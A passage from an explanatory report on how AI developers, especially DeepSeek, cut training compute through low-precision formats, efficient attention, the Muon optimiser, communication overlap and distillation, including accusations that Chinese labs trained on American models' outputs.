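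In Tencent's formula, the penalty for low precision grows as a model of fixed size trains on more text, so past some point more text makes the loss worse. Theorists have only begun to explain such results. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) studies a much simpler kind of model.

### Four-bit training

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) tested 4-bit training at a more realistic length. NVFP4 stores numbers in FP4, with an FP8 scaling factor for each block of 16 numbers and an FP32 factor for the whole table. A rival format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and limits the factors to powers of two, so it fits the data less closely.

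The Nvidia team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once with NVFP4 and once with FP8. It needed four techniques to keep the 4-bit run stable:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the model, stayed in BF16. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged.
- The software rounded gradients at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.7 becomes 3 with a probability of 70% and 2 with a probability of 30%, so the average is right and errors don't build up in one direction.
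- A Hadamard transform mixed each group of 16 numbers before the weight-gradient multiplication, which spread outliers across the group.
- Weights shared scaling factors in 16 × 16 blocks, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded weights.

The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62 for the FP8 model. It did slightly better on average in mathematics but worse in coding, where it averaged 56.7 against 59.5.

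Nvidia's paper mainly covers accuracy, with little on running time, but a rough estimate suggests a modest gain in speed. On Nvidia's GB200, FP4 arithmetic has twice the peak speed of FP8. If 16% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the run is only about 1.35 times as fast as one entirely in FP8. By Kaplan's exponent, making up for a 1.5% higher loss takes about 35% more compute, which would cancel the gain. On the newer GB300, where FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, the same estimate gives a net gain of about 1.24 times. Developers can do better by keeping the sensitive layers in FP8 instead of BF16, or by switching to higher precision for the last stage of training, which the Nvidia team found narrows the gap in loss.

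Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter MoE model with about 3 billion active parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The final training loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for the dense model and less than 0.81% above it for the MoE model, 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points closer than with Nvidia's 2025 method. But the dense model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

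They also found that short tests are misleading, because weaker methods often looked better at first and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. This weakens the scaling-law evidence on both sides, since Kumar's longest runs used 26 billion tokens and Tencent's used 100 billion.

### Where DeepSeek-V4 uses FP4

DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit weights could give the impression that DeepSeek trained the whole model in FP4. The V4 report places FP4 in two parts of the model, and introduces it during post-training:

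- the weights of the MoE experts
- the query and key values in the indexer, the component of V4's attention that picks which earlier text a token should use

DeepSeek uses quantisation-aware training, in which the model trains with the rounding already applied. The software rounds the FP32 master weights to FP4 (in the MXFP4 format), then converts them to FP8 for the calculation, so the expert layers still train at FP8 speed. Because FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4, this conversion loses nothing as long as the scaling factors within a block don't differ too much. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition.

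The technique makes the model cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues had found that rounding a finished model to lower precision does more harm the more text it has trained on, and does less harm to models trained at low precision. The technique also helps training indirectly, because during reinforcement learning the model generates its attempts with real FP4 weights, which take up less memory and load faster.

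### Which chips support which formats

A format speeds up arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for it. Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800, has FP8 circuits but none for FP4. DeepSeek noted that chips at the time supported only one scaling factor per tensor (a whole table of numbers), so it had to apply separate factors to smaller blocks in software. Blackwell, the next generation, applies a factor to each block in hardware and adds up the products in FP32, which removes the two main problems DeepSeek had to work around.

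Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. The Ascend 910 series handles BF16 and 8-bit integers but has no FP8 arithmetic, so V3's scheme would not speed up a training run on those chips. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next generation, the Ascend 950, would support FP8, HiFloat8 (Huawei's own 8-bit floating-point format) and 4-bit formats.

| Chips | FP8 | FP4 | Scaling factors in hardware |
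|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H800, H20) | About 2× BF16 | No | One per tensor |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2× BF16 | 4× BF16 | One per block of 16 or 32 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB300) | 2× BF16 | 6× BF16 | One per block of 16 or 32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 series | No | No | No FP8 or FP4 to scale |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (as announced) | Yes | 2× FP8 | Per block in its MX formats |

FP8 helped DeepSeek get more computing power from its H800s. FP4 training helps Chinese developers less because US rules keep the Nvidia chips that run it fastest out of China. Hopper chips such as the H800 gain no speed from going below FP8, while the GB300's peak speed in FP4 is up to three times its peak in FP8.

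## Attention, optimisers and communication between chips

Lower precision speeds up a chip's arithmetic, but this doesn't help while the chip is waiting for data. Developers have also reduced the amount of arithmetic by redesigning attention, looked for optimisers that improve the model more with each batch, and rearranged the work so that chips keep calculating while data is in transit.

### Why attention gets expensive on long texts

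Attention gives each token three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what the token needs from the earlier text, the key what a token has to offer, and the value the content it passes on. To update a token, the layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax.
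3. It averages the values with those weights.

In one line:

output_t = Σ softmax(q_t · k_j / √d) × v_j, summed over all tokens j up to t

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Each layer runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 per layer.

A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 attention scores per head, or about 8.4 million for 4,096 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total number of scores and doubles the number per token.

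Computing attention scores takes a small share of training compute on short passages. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that training V3 on 4,096-token passages takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter gives 222 billion for V3's 37 billion active parameters, so the attention scores account for roughly the other 28 billion, or 11%. At 128,000 tokens they would take about 900 billion FLOP per token, four times as much as everything else.

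DeepSeek-V3 took about five times as many GPU-hours per token to train on long passages as on short ones. Its main training run, on passages of up to 4,096 tokens, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 32,000-token passages and another 1,000 on 128,000-token passages. These steps took 119,000 GPU-hours and, going by the batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, covered about 126 billion tokens. The extra arithmetic accounts for roughly a threefold increase, and the chips presumably also ran less efficiently.

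### The key-value cache and latent attention

A model generates text one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read through it for every new token, so on long texts memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does.

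With ordinary attention, a layer of V3's size would store 32,768 numbers per token (128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers). DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores 576. A learned matrix compresses the token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 512, and the cache holds only this "latent" vector and one 64-number key that records the token's position. Other learned matrices expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads when the layer needs them.

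DeepSeek-V3 caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B needs 328, even though both save memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up about 7 gigabytes and Llama's about 52, on chips that typically have 80 gigabytes of memory.

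Pre-training does not need a cache, because the model has the whole passage from the start and processes all its tokens at once. Latent attention therefore mainly makes a model more efficient to run after training. It helps training indirectly, by speeding up text generation in reinforcement learning.

### Sparse and compressed attention

Latent attention makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry. In V3.2, DeepSeek used DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reads only some of them. A small component called the indexer roughly scores every earlier token, and full attention then runs only on the highest-scoring tokens.

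DeepSeek combined this idea with compression in V4, which alternates between two types of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry and lets the indexer choose among the entries. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads them all. Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most. For V4-Pro and a text of a million tokens, this gives:

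| Layer type | Entries stored | Entries read per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse attention | 250,000 | 1,024 |
| Heavily compressed attention | about 7,800 | about 7,800 |

The table leaves out the 128 recent tokens. It also understates the computation in the sparse layers, because the indexer still has to score all 250,000 entries, though with short vectors and 4-bit arithmetic. The computation per token is much lower, but it still grows with the length of the text.

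DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP as V3.2 to generate a token at a length of one million tokens, and 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. These savings shrink as the text gets shorter. On a very short text, V4-Pro should need more FLOP than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion.

No test cleanly isolates how much the compression reduces quality. Before post-training, V4-Pro scored 51.5 on LongBench-V2, a test of long-text understanding, against 40.2 for V3.2, but V4-Pro is also a larger model. V4-Flash is smaller than V3.2 and scored 44.7, which suggests that any loss is modest at that test's lengths. On a test that hides eight similar items in a long text and asks for one of them, DeepSeek measured accuracy above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens, but 0.59 at a million.

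How much computation these designs save in training depends on passage length. Eliminating the computation of attention scores entirely would have cut the arithmetic in V3's main training run by only 11%. DeepSeek began training V4 on 4,096-token passages with ordinary attention, then introduced sparse attention when it lengthened the passages to 64,000 tokens, and later extended them to a million. At a million tokens, computing scores as V3 does would take about 7 trillion FLOP per token, over 30 times as much as the rest of the model. The new attention therefore makes very long passages practical in both training and use, but barely reduces the computation needed to train on short ones.

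### What Muon does differently

The backward pass gives every parameter a gradient, and the optimiser decides how far to move each parameter in response. AdamW, the standard choice, handles every parameter separately:

change = −learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient over recent steps. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which evens out the step sizes so that a parameter with consistently small gradients still moves. It also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, a technique called weight decay.

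Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works on a whole table of weights at once. Mathematically, an update to a table is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Often a few directions are much stronger than the others, so the model keeps learning along those and neglects the rest. Muon keeps the directions of the averaged gradient but sets all their strengths to 1:

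M = U Σ Vᵀ becomes U Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions and Σ the strengths. Calculating them exactly would be slow, so Muon uses repeated matrix multiplications that change each strength x as follows:

x → a·x + b·x³ + c·x⁵

DeepSeek runs ten rounds of this for V4. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315, which raise small strengths quickly. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then varies between about 0.7 and 1.1. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which settle it at 1.

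### How much compute Muon saves

Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW for the same result. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, an MoE model with 16 billion parameters. That would cut the cost of training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from $17 million to about $8.4 million, the same saving as a perfect switch from BF16 to FP8.

The figure is Moonshot's own, and these comparisons are very sensitive to how well the developers tune the baseline. By the exponent Kaplan's team fitted, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, so Muon would appear to halve the compute needed if its loss were 3.4% lower than AdamW's for the same compute. If poor settings had raised AdamW's loss by 1.5%, the true saving would be about a third rather than half of the compute.

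DeepSeek switched to Muon for most of V4's parameters and credits it with faster convergence and greater stability, but doesn't report training the same model with AdamW for comparison. The choice is still some evidence for Muon, since a failed run at V4's scale would have been expensive, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves.

Muon's extra arithmetic probably adds little to training time. When DeepSeek measured V3 with AdamW, the optimiser step took only 0.29 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, so an optimiser four times as slow would add about 4%. The main difficulty is that Muon needs each weight table whole, while training software usually splits the tables into pieces and updates them on different chips, which suits AdamW. DeepSeek wrote software that distributes whole tables evenly across chips, using less than 10% extra memory for the tables outside the experts.

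V4 also changes the residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running vector. Hyper-connections widen this vector into several parallel copies (four in V4) and let the model learn how to mix them between layers. In DeepSeek's tests, stacking many such layers often made training unstable. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version requires each table of mixing weights to have no negative numbers and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the signal. This adds 6.7% to the time of the main stage of a training step, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the compute needed for a given quality by about 6% or more.

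The closest thing to a test of these changes is a comparison between V4-Flash and V3.2. V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens with 13 billion active parameters. By the basic formula that is 2.5e24 FLOP, about a quarter less than the 3.3e24 for V3, the model that V3.2 updates. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (68.3 against 65.5), but did worse on BigCodeBench, a coding test (56.8 against 63.9). Better data and a sparser design could explain much of the improvement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Muon or any other single change.

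### Multi-token prediction

Normally, training scores the model only on the next token. Multi-token prediction adds a small module that also predicts the one after it. Take the text "the cat sat on". At "cat", the main model predicts "sat". The module combines the main model's vector at "cat" with the actual next token, "sat", passes the result through one extra transformer layer, and predicts "on". DeepSeek adds its error to the training loss:

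loss = next-token loss + λ × second-token loss

For V3, λ was 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that. The hope is that the model learns more from each passage and learns to plan slightly ahead.

DeepSeek reports that the objective improved V3's overall benchmark performance. V3's dimensions imply that the extra layer and the second run of the output layer add about 4% to the arithmetic per token, which the gain has to outweigh.

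The benefit in use is larger and easier to measure. DeepSeek can discard the module after training, or keep it to draft tokens that the main model checks while it generates the next one. In DeepSeek's live service, the main model accepted 80–90% of the drafts, and each user received text 1.8 times as fast. However, the chips served slightly fewer tokens in total, so the method mainly speeds up output for individual users. DeepSeek kept it unchanged in V4.

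### The H800's slower links

Nvidia slowed the H800's links to comply with the US export rules of 2022. NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second counting both directions, compared with 900 on the H100. Servers are connected by a separate network, InfiniBand, which runs at 50 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction.

DeepSeek made two design choices to suit these speeds. First, it avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications across chips and requires constant traffic over NVLink. This required cutting the memory that training uses. Second, it limited how far a token's data can travel. V3's 256 ordinary experts per layer sit in eight groups, with each group on one server. The router sends each token to eight experts on at most four servers. The data crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then forwards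 it to the other chips there, so at most four copies cross the slow network instead of eight.

### Computing while data is in transit

Even so, DeepSeek found that moving data to and from the experts would take about as long as the arithmetic. If a chip did one and then the other, its arithmetic units would be idle about half the time.

DualPipe, DeepSeek's scheduling method, overlaps computation with communication. DeepSeek spreads V3's layers over 16 groups of chips, and small batches pass through the groups in sequence. On each chip, DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. It splits both passes into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' arithmetic, and collecting the results, so that the chip can compute for one batch while it sends or receives data for the other.

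DualPipe also feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle periods at the start and end of each step but requires two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding from both ends later turned out to be unnecessary.

DeepSeek wrote low-level code that reserves 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for sending, forwarding and receiving data. If arithmetic slows in proportion, a step that would take 2 units of time with arithmetic and communication done in turn (1 unit each) takes about 1.18 when they overlap, which is 1.7 times as fast. This is only an estimate, because DeepSeek published no V3 run without the overlap.

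DeepSeek reports that, with the overlap, V3 trained on 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 H800s. Utilisation was 43.7% of the chips' BF16 peak, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention scores that the model never uses. Both figures are above the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for H800s. By the 1.7 estimate, utilisation without the overlap would have been about 26%, and the same run would have cost 1.7 times as much. But most of V3's matrix arithmetic ran in FP8, and utilisation was only about 20% of the FP8 peak. Chips also still waited during gaps in the assembly line, which took up 2.1 of every 19.9 seconds.

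DeepSeek went further in V4 by splitting the experts into small waves, so that a chip can start on one wave while data for the next is still arriving. When running models rather than training them, it measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use and up to 1.96 times where fast responses matter, such as generating text for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips.

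### Sending less data to the experts

Another approach is to send less data. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a token's vector changes only gradually as it moves through the layers. In DeepSeek-V3, the inputs to neighbouring MoE layers have a cosine similarity of about 94%, where 100% would mean they point in the same direction. The paper's method, EchoMoE, sends the full vector only at about every fourth layer. At the layers in between, it sends a compressed version of the difference, and it compresses the experts' results on the way back.

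The team, mostly from the Quebec AI institute Mila, tested EchoMoE on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, running on 32 H100s in four servers. One version cut traffic between servers by 58% and let the chips process 22.6% more tokens, but the average score over 18 benchmarks fell from 66.9 to 63.1, a large loss for that gain. A milder version cut traffic by 46% and lowered the average score by 2 points. The team also tested the method on a full-size DeepSeek-V3, where throughput rose by 15%, but the model had random weights, so that test could not measure quality.

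All these tests used models that had already been trained. The team expects similar savings during training but did not measure them. A model trained with EchoMoE from the start might also lose less quality than one converted afterwards. Some developers already use a simpler kind of compression, Nvidia's LatentMoE design, which shortens each token's vector before sending it to the experts and so reduces both traffic and arithmetic.

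### Which techniques mainly make up for restricted chips

Latent and compressed attention, Muon and multi-token prediction reduce arithmetic or memory on any chip and are unrelated to the H800's links. DeepSeek has published how they work, so an American developer with better chips can make the same savings.

The communication work is harder to classify. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink is slow, so that choice is a repair. But the H100's network between servers is no faster than the H800's, and the H100 servers in the EchoMoE tests have the same 50 gigabytes per second per chip as DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues cite measurements by the AI company Perplexity of DeepSeek-V3 running on 128 H100s, in which expert traffic took about 60% of the time in each layer, and 32% after overlapping.

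A formula in DeepSeek's V4 report gives a rough idea of which link was the bottleneck. Computation can hide communication completely if

chip speed / link speed ≤ 2 × the inner width of an expert

with chip speed in FLOP per second and link speed in bytes per second. V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, and its chips averaged 385 trillion FLOP per second, so each chip needed about 94 gigabytes per second. The H800's NVLink provides 200 in each direction, which is enough. InfiniBand's 50 is not, but the limit of four servers per token halves the traffic on that network to about 47. By this estimate, DualPipe and the routing limit mostly dealt with a bottleneck that H100 users share, and the H800's slower NVLink was a smaller problem for expert traffic.

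Nvidia's newer GB200 systems connect 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, 18 times the speed of DeepSeek's InfiniBand links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that one exchange of expert data when V3 generates text would take 6.7 microseconds on such a system and 121 on InfiniBand. Overlapping communication with arithmetic therefore saves much less time for developers who can buy GB200s than for Chinese developers still using Hopper chips.

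## Training on the outputs of stronger models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Large developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Distillation has become the most disputed way of saving compute because a developer with few chips can use it to copy abilities that another company paid to create.

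### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. For example, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The label "BMW" omits this information, so they trained the student model on all of the teacher model's probabilities.

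A confident teacher produces probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them with a "temperature", T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for answer i. Raw scores of 10, 6 and 2 give probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 4. The student works out its own probabilities, q_i, at the same temperature, and training reduces this loss:

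loss = −Σ p_i × log q_i

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the correct answers are known, the student also trains on those, with a lower weight.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. When it was trained this way without any images of a 3, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test after one constant was adjusted. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

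A student model can often learn from much less data when it trains on a stronger model's output probabilities, because each example teaches it more. However, Hinton's team mainly wanted models that took less compute to run, and their results on small networks don't establish how much compute distillation saves in training a language model.

### Training on generated answers

Companies that sell access to a language model normally return text, not the probability of every possible token, so outsiders usually distill a teacher model by collecting its answers and training a student on them as ordinary text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this use of "distillation" inaccurate, though the mathematics is closely related. If the teacher picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the student's average loss over many answers equals the formula above at a temperature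 of 1. The text is a noisy sample of those probabilities, so the student needs more of it to learn the same thing.

Generated text also has the advantage that the developer can throw away bad answers. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it built on V3 and released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a set of about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 general ones, which DeepSeek also used to train Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

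The student saves compute because it learns from a selection of finished answers and skips most of the trial and error that produced them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model made 16 attempts at each question and 512 attempts per training step. The second of two large reinforcement learning stages ran for 1,700 steps. If the batch size stayed the same, that stage alone took about 870,000 attempts.

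Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens. By the basic formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7e20 FLOP

That is about 720 GPU-hours, or $1,400, at the speed and price assumed for the hypothetical model in the cost calculation. Epoch AI estimates that R1's own training took about 4e24 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much compute. But the $1,400 excludes the student's pre-training by Alibaba.

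The answers also cost money to generate. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000, far more than the training itself but little compared with the millions of dollars that pre-training costs.

### How much compute it saves

The R1 students give the most detailed evidence. Epoch AI compares the Qwen2.5 versions with their teacher on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, a larger set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Parameter counts are in billions.

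| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI infers from these results that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It takes the large difference between the two tests as a reason not to rely on either.

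GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The smallest student is not far above chance on these science questions, although it solves 84% of the MATH problems. One likely reason for the gap is that a model can learn how to work through problems from relatively few examples, while storing facts takes parameters. The 32-billion-parameter student does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion parameters in which to store facts.

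Epoch AI also looked for cases in which a student kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many subjects, and found two rough comparisons:

- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound.
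- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

Neither comparison measures training compute directly. Olmo 3 used less data, and the mini models have fewer parameters but may have trained on more tokens. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut training compute severalfold while keeping broad abilities, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap between many Chinese developers and the leading American companies. If the saving were threefold, the hypothetical model would cost about $5.6 million instead of $17 million.

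Some dollar estimates are much higher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that distilling American models saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research and development, but he gives no calculation.

### What a student does not learn

Small student models lose breadth, as the GPQA column shows. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Benchmark scores may also overstate what distilled models can do, because training on a teacher's answers to problems like those in a benchmark will raise that score more than the model's general ability.

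Reinforcement learning is still necessary. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model usually has to learn from its own attempts at large scale to reason across many kinds of task. DeepSeek's results support him. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model with reinforcement learning and no worked solutions, and it scored 77.9% on AIME, close to R1, and 75.8% on GPQA, above R1. Guo and colleagues attribute this kind of ability to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

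A stronger model can supply some of the ingredients for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had the company's model, Claude, grade answers against written criteria, which provides the reward signal. It also says that developers can use a model to write tens of thousands of training tasks. But the model being trained still has to generate its own attempts, which takes chips.

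### Accusations and replies

In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to the law and policy site Just Security. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data consisted of web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek did not include intentionally. A model can therefore learn from a stronger model indirectly, through the open web. Their statement covers V3's pre-training but not the data DeepSeek used in post-training.

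In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms of service to train their models on Claude's answers. Its first published count was over 16 million exchanges, mostly aimed at coding, tool use and reasoning. It also accused Alibaba in June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and published larger figures in September, according to Exame. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

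| Company | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
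| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | 120 billion |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't simply be added. Michael Horowitz, another of the council's fellows, attributes the whole February total to DeepSeek, but Anthropic attributed less than 1% of it to the company. If each exchange had 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek's share would have been well under the 4 billion tokens that trained the R1 students, and MiniMax's would have been more than 30 times those 4 billion. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

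The US government has made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo of 23 April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

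On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware. CyberScoop reported that they also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

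The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The embassy also said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026). Moonshot denied using distillation to improve Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's design. The other companies have denied the accusations or not commented, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

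Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check its logs. It also argues that distillation explains a significant part of their progress, and that their progress therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. Some independent evidence supports the basic accusation. GSMinfo reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models train on answers from ChatGPT and other American models.

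The evidence on how much the models gained is much weaker. Anthropic's February disclosure gives the number of exchanges but not how much any model improved. Some exchanges may not have produced training data, since Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Attempts to infer whose outputs a model was trained on from the words and phrases it tends to use suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give these attempts.

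### When the teacher is out of reach

American developers have strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and by late 2026 there were signs that this was slowing Chinese releases. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (26 November 2026) reported that, according to Reuters' sources, the company had missed that date. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards and expected new US limits on computing power to push the launch into early 2027 or later.

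This account comes from one anonymous source and doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from Z.ai's other problems. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Three days before the Reuters report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

If the account is right, distillation depends on competitors in a way that other efficiency techniques, such as an MoE design or a better optimiser, do not, because the student's developer needs access to a stronger model. It also saves money only for the follower, since another company has already paid to train the teacher. The leading developer has no stronger outside model to learn from, so distillation mainly helps others catch up.

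Even with full access, a follower has to wait for the teacher's release, collect its answers and train on them, which takes months. The leading companies can lengthen that wait by reserving their best models for themselves or for selected customers. Companies can't withhold a teacher whose weights are already public, such as R1, but it can only pass on capabilities it already has.

A developer that loses access to one or two companies' models can still train on the outputs of others. According to GSMinfo's account of the Reuters report, Moonshot began training on outputs from Google's and Meta's models when answers from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to get. Moonshot still expects longer gaps between its major releases, mainly because it may lose the computing power it rents abroad.

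## What published training costs include and leave out

Training costs published by Chinese developers or attributed to them range from $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1 to $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. None of these figures is the full cost of developing a model. Some cover a single stage of training, others cover the whole final training run, and at least one comes from an anonymous source who may not have said what it covered.

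### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. Nearly all of it went on the main pre-training run:

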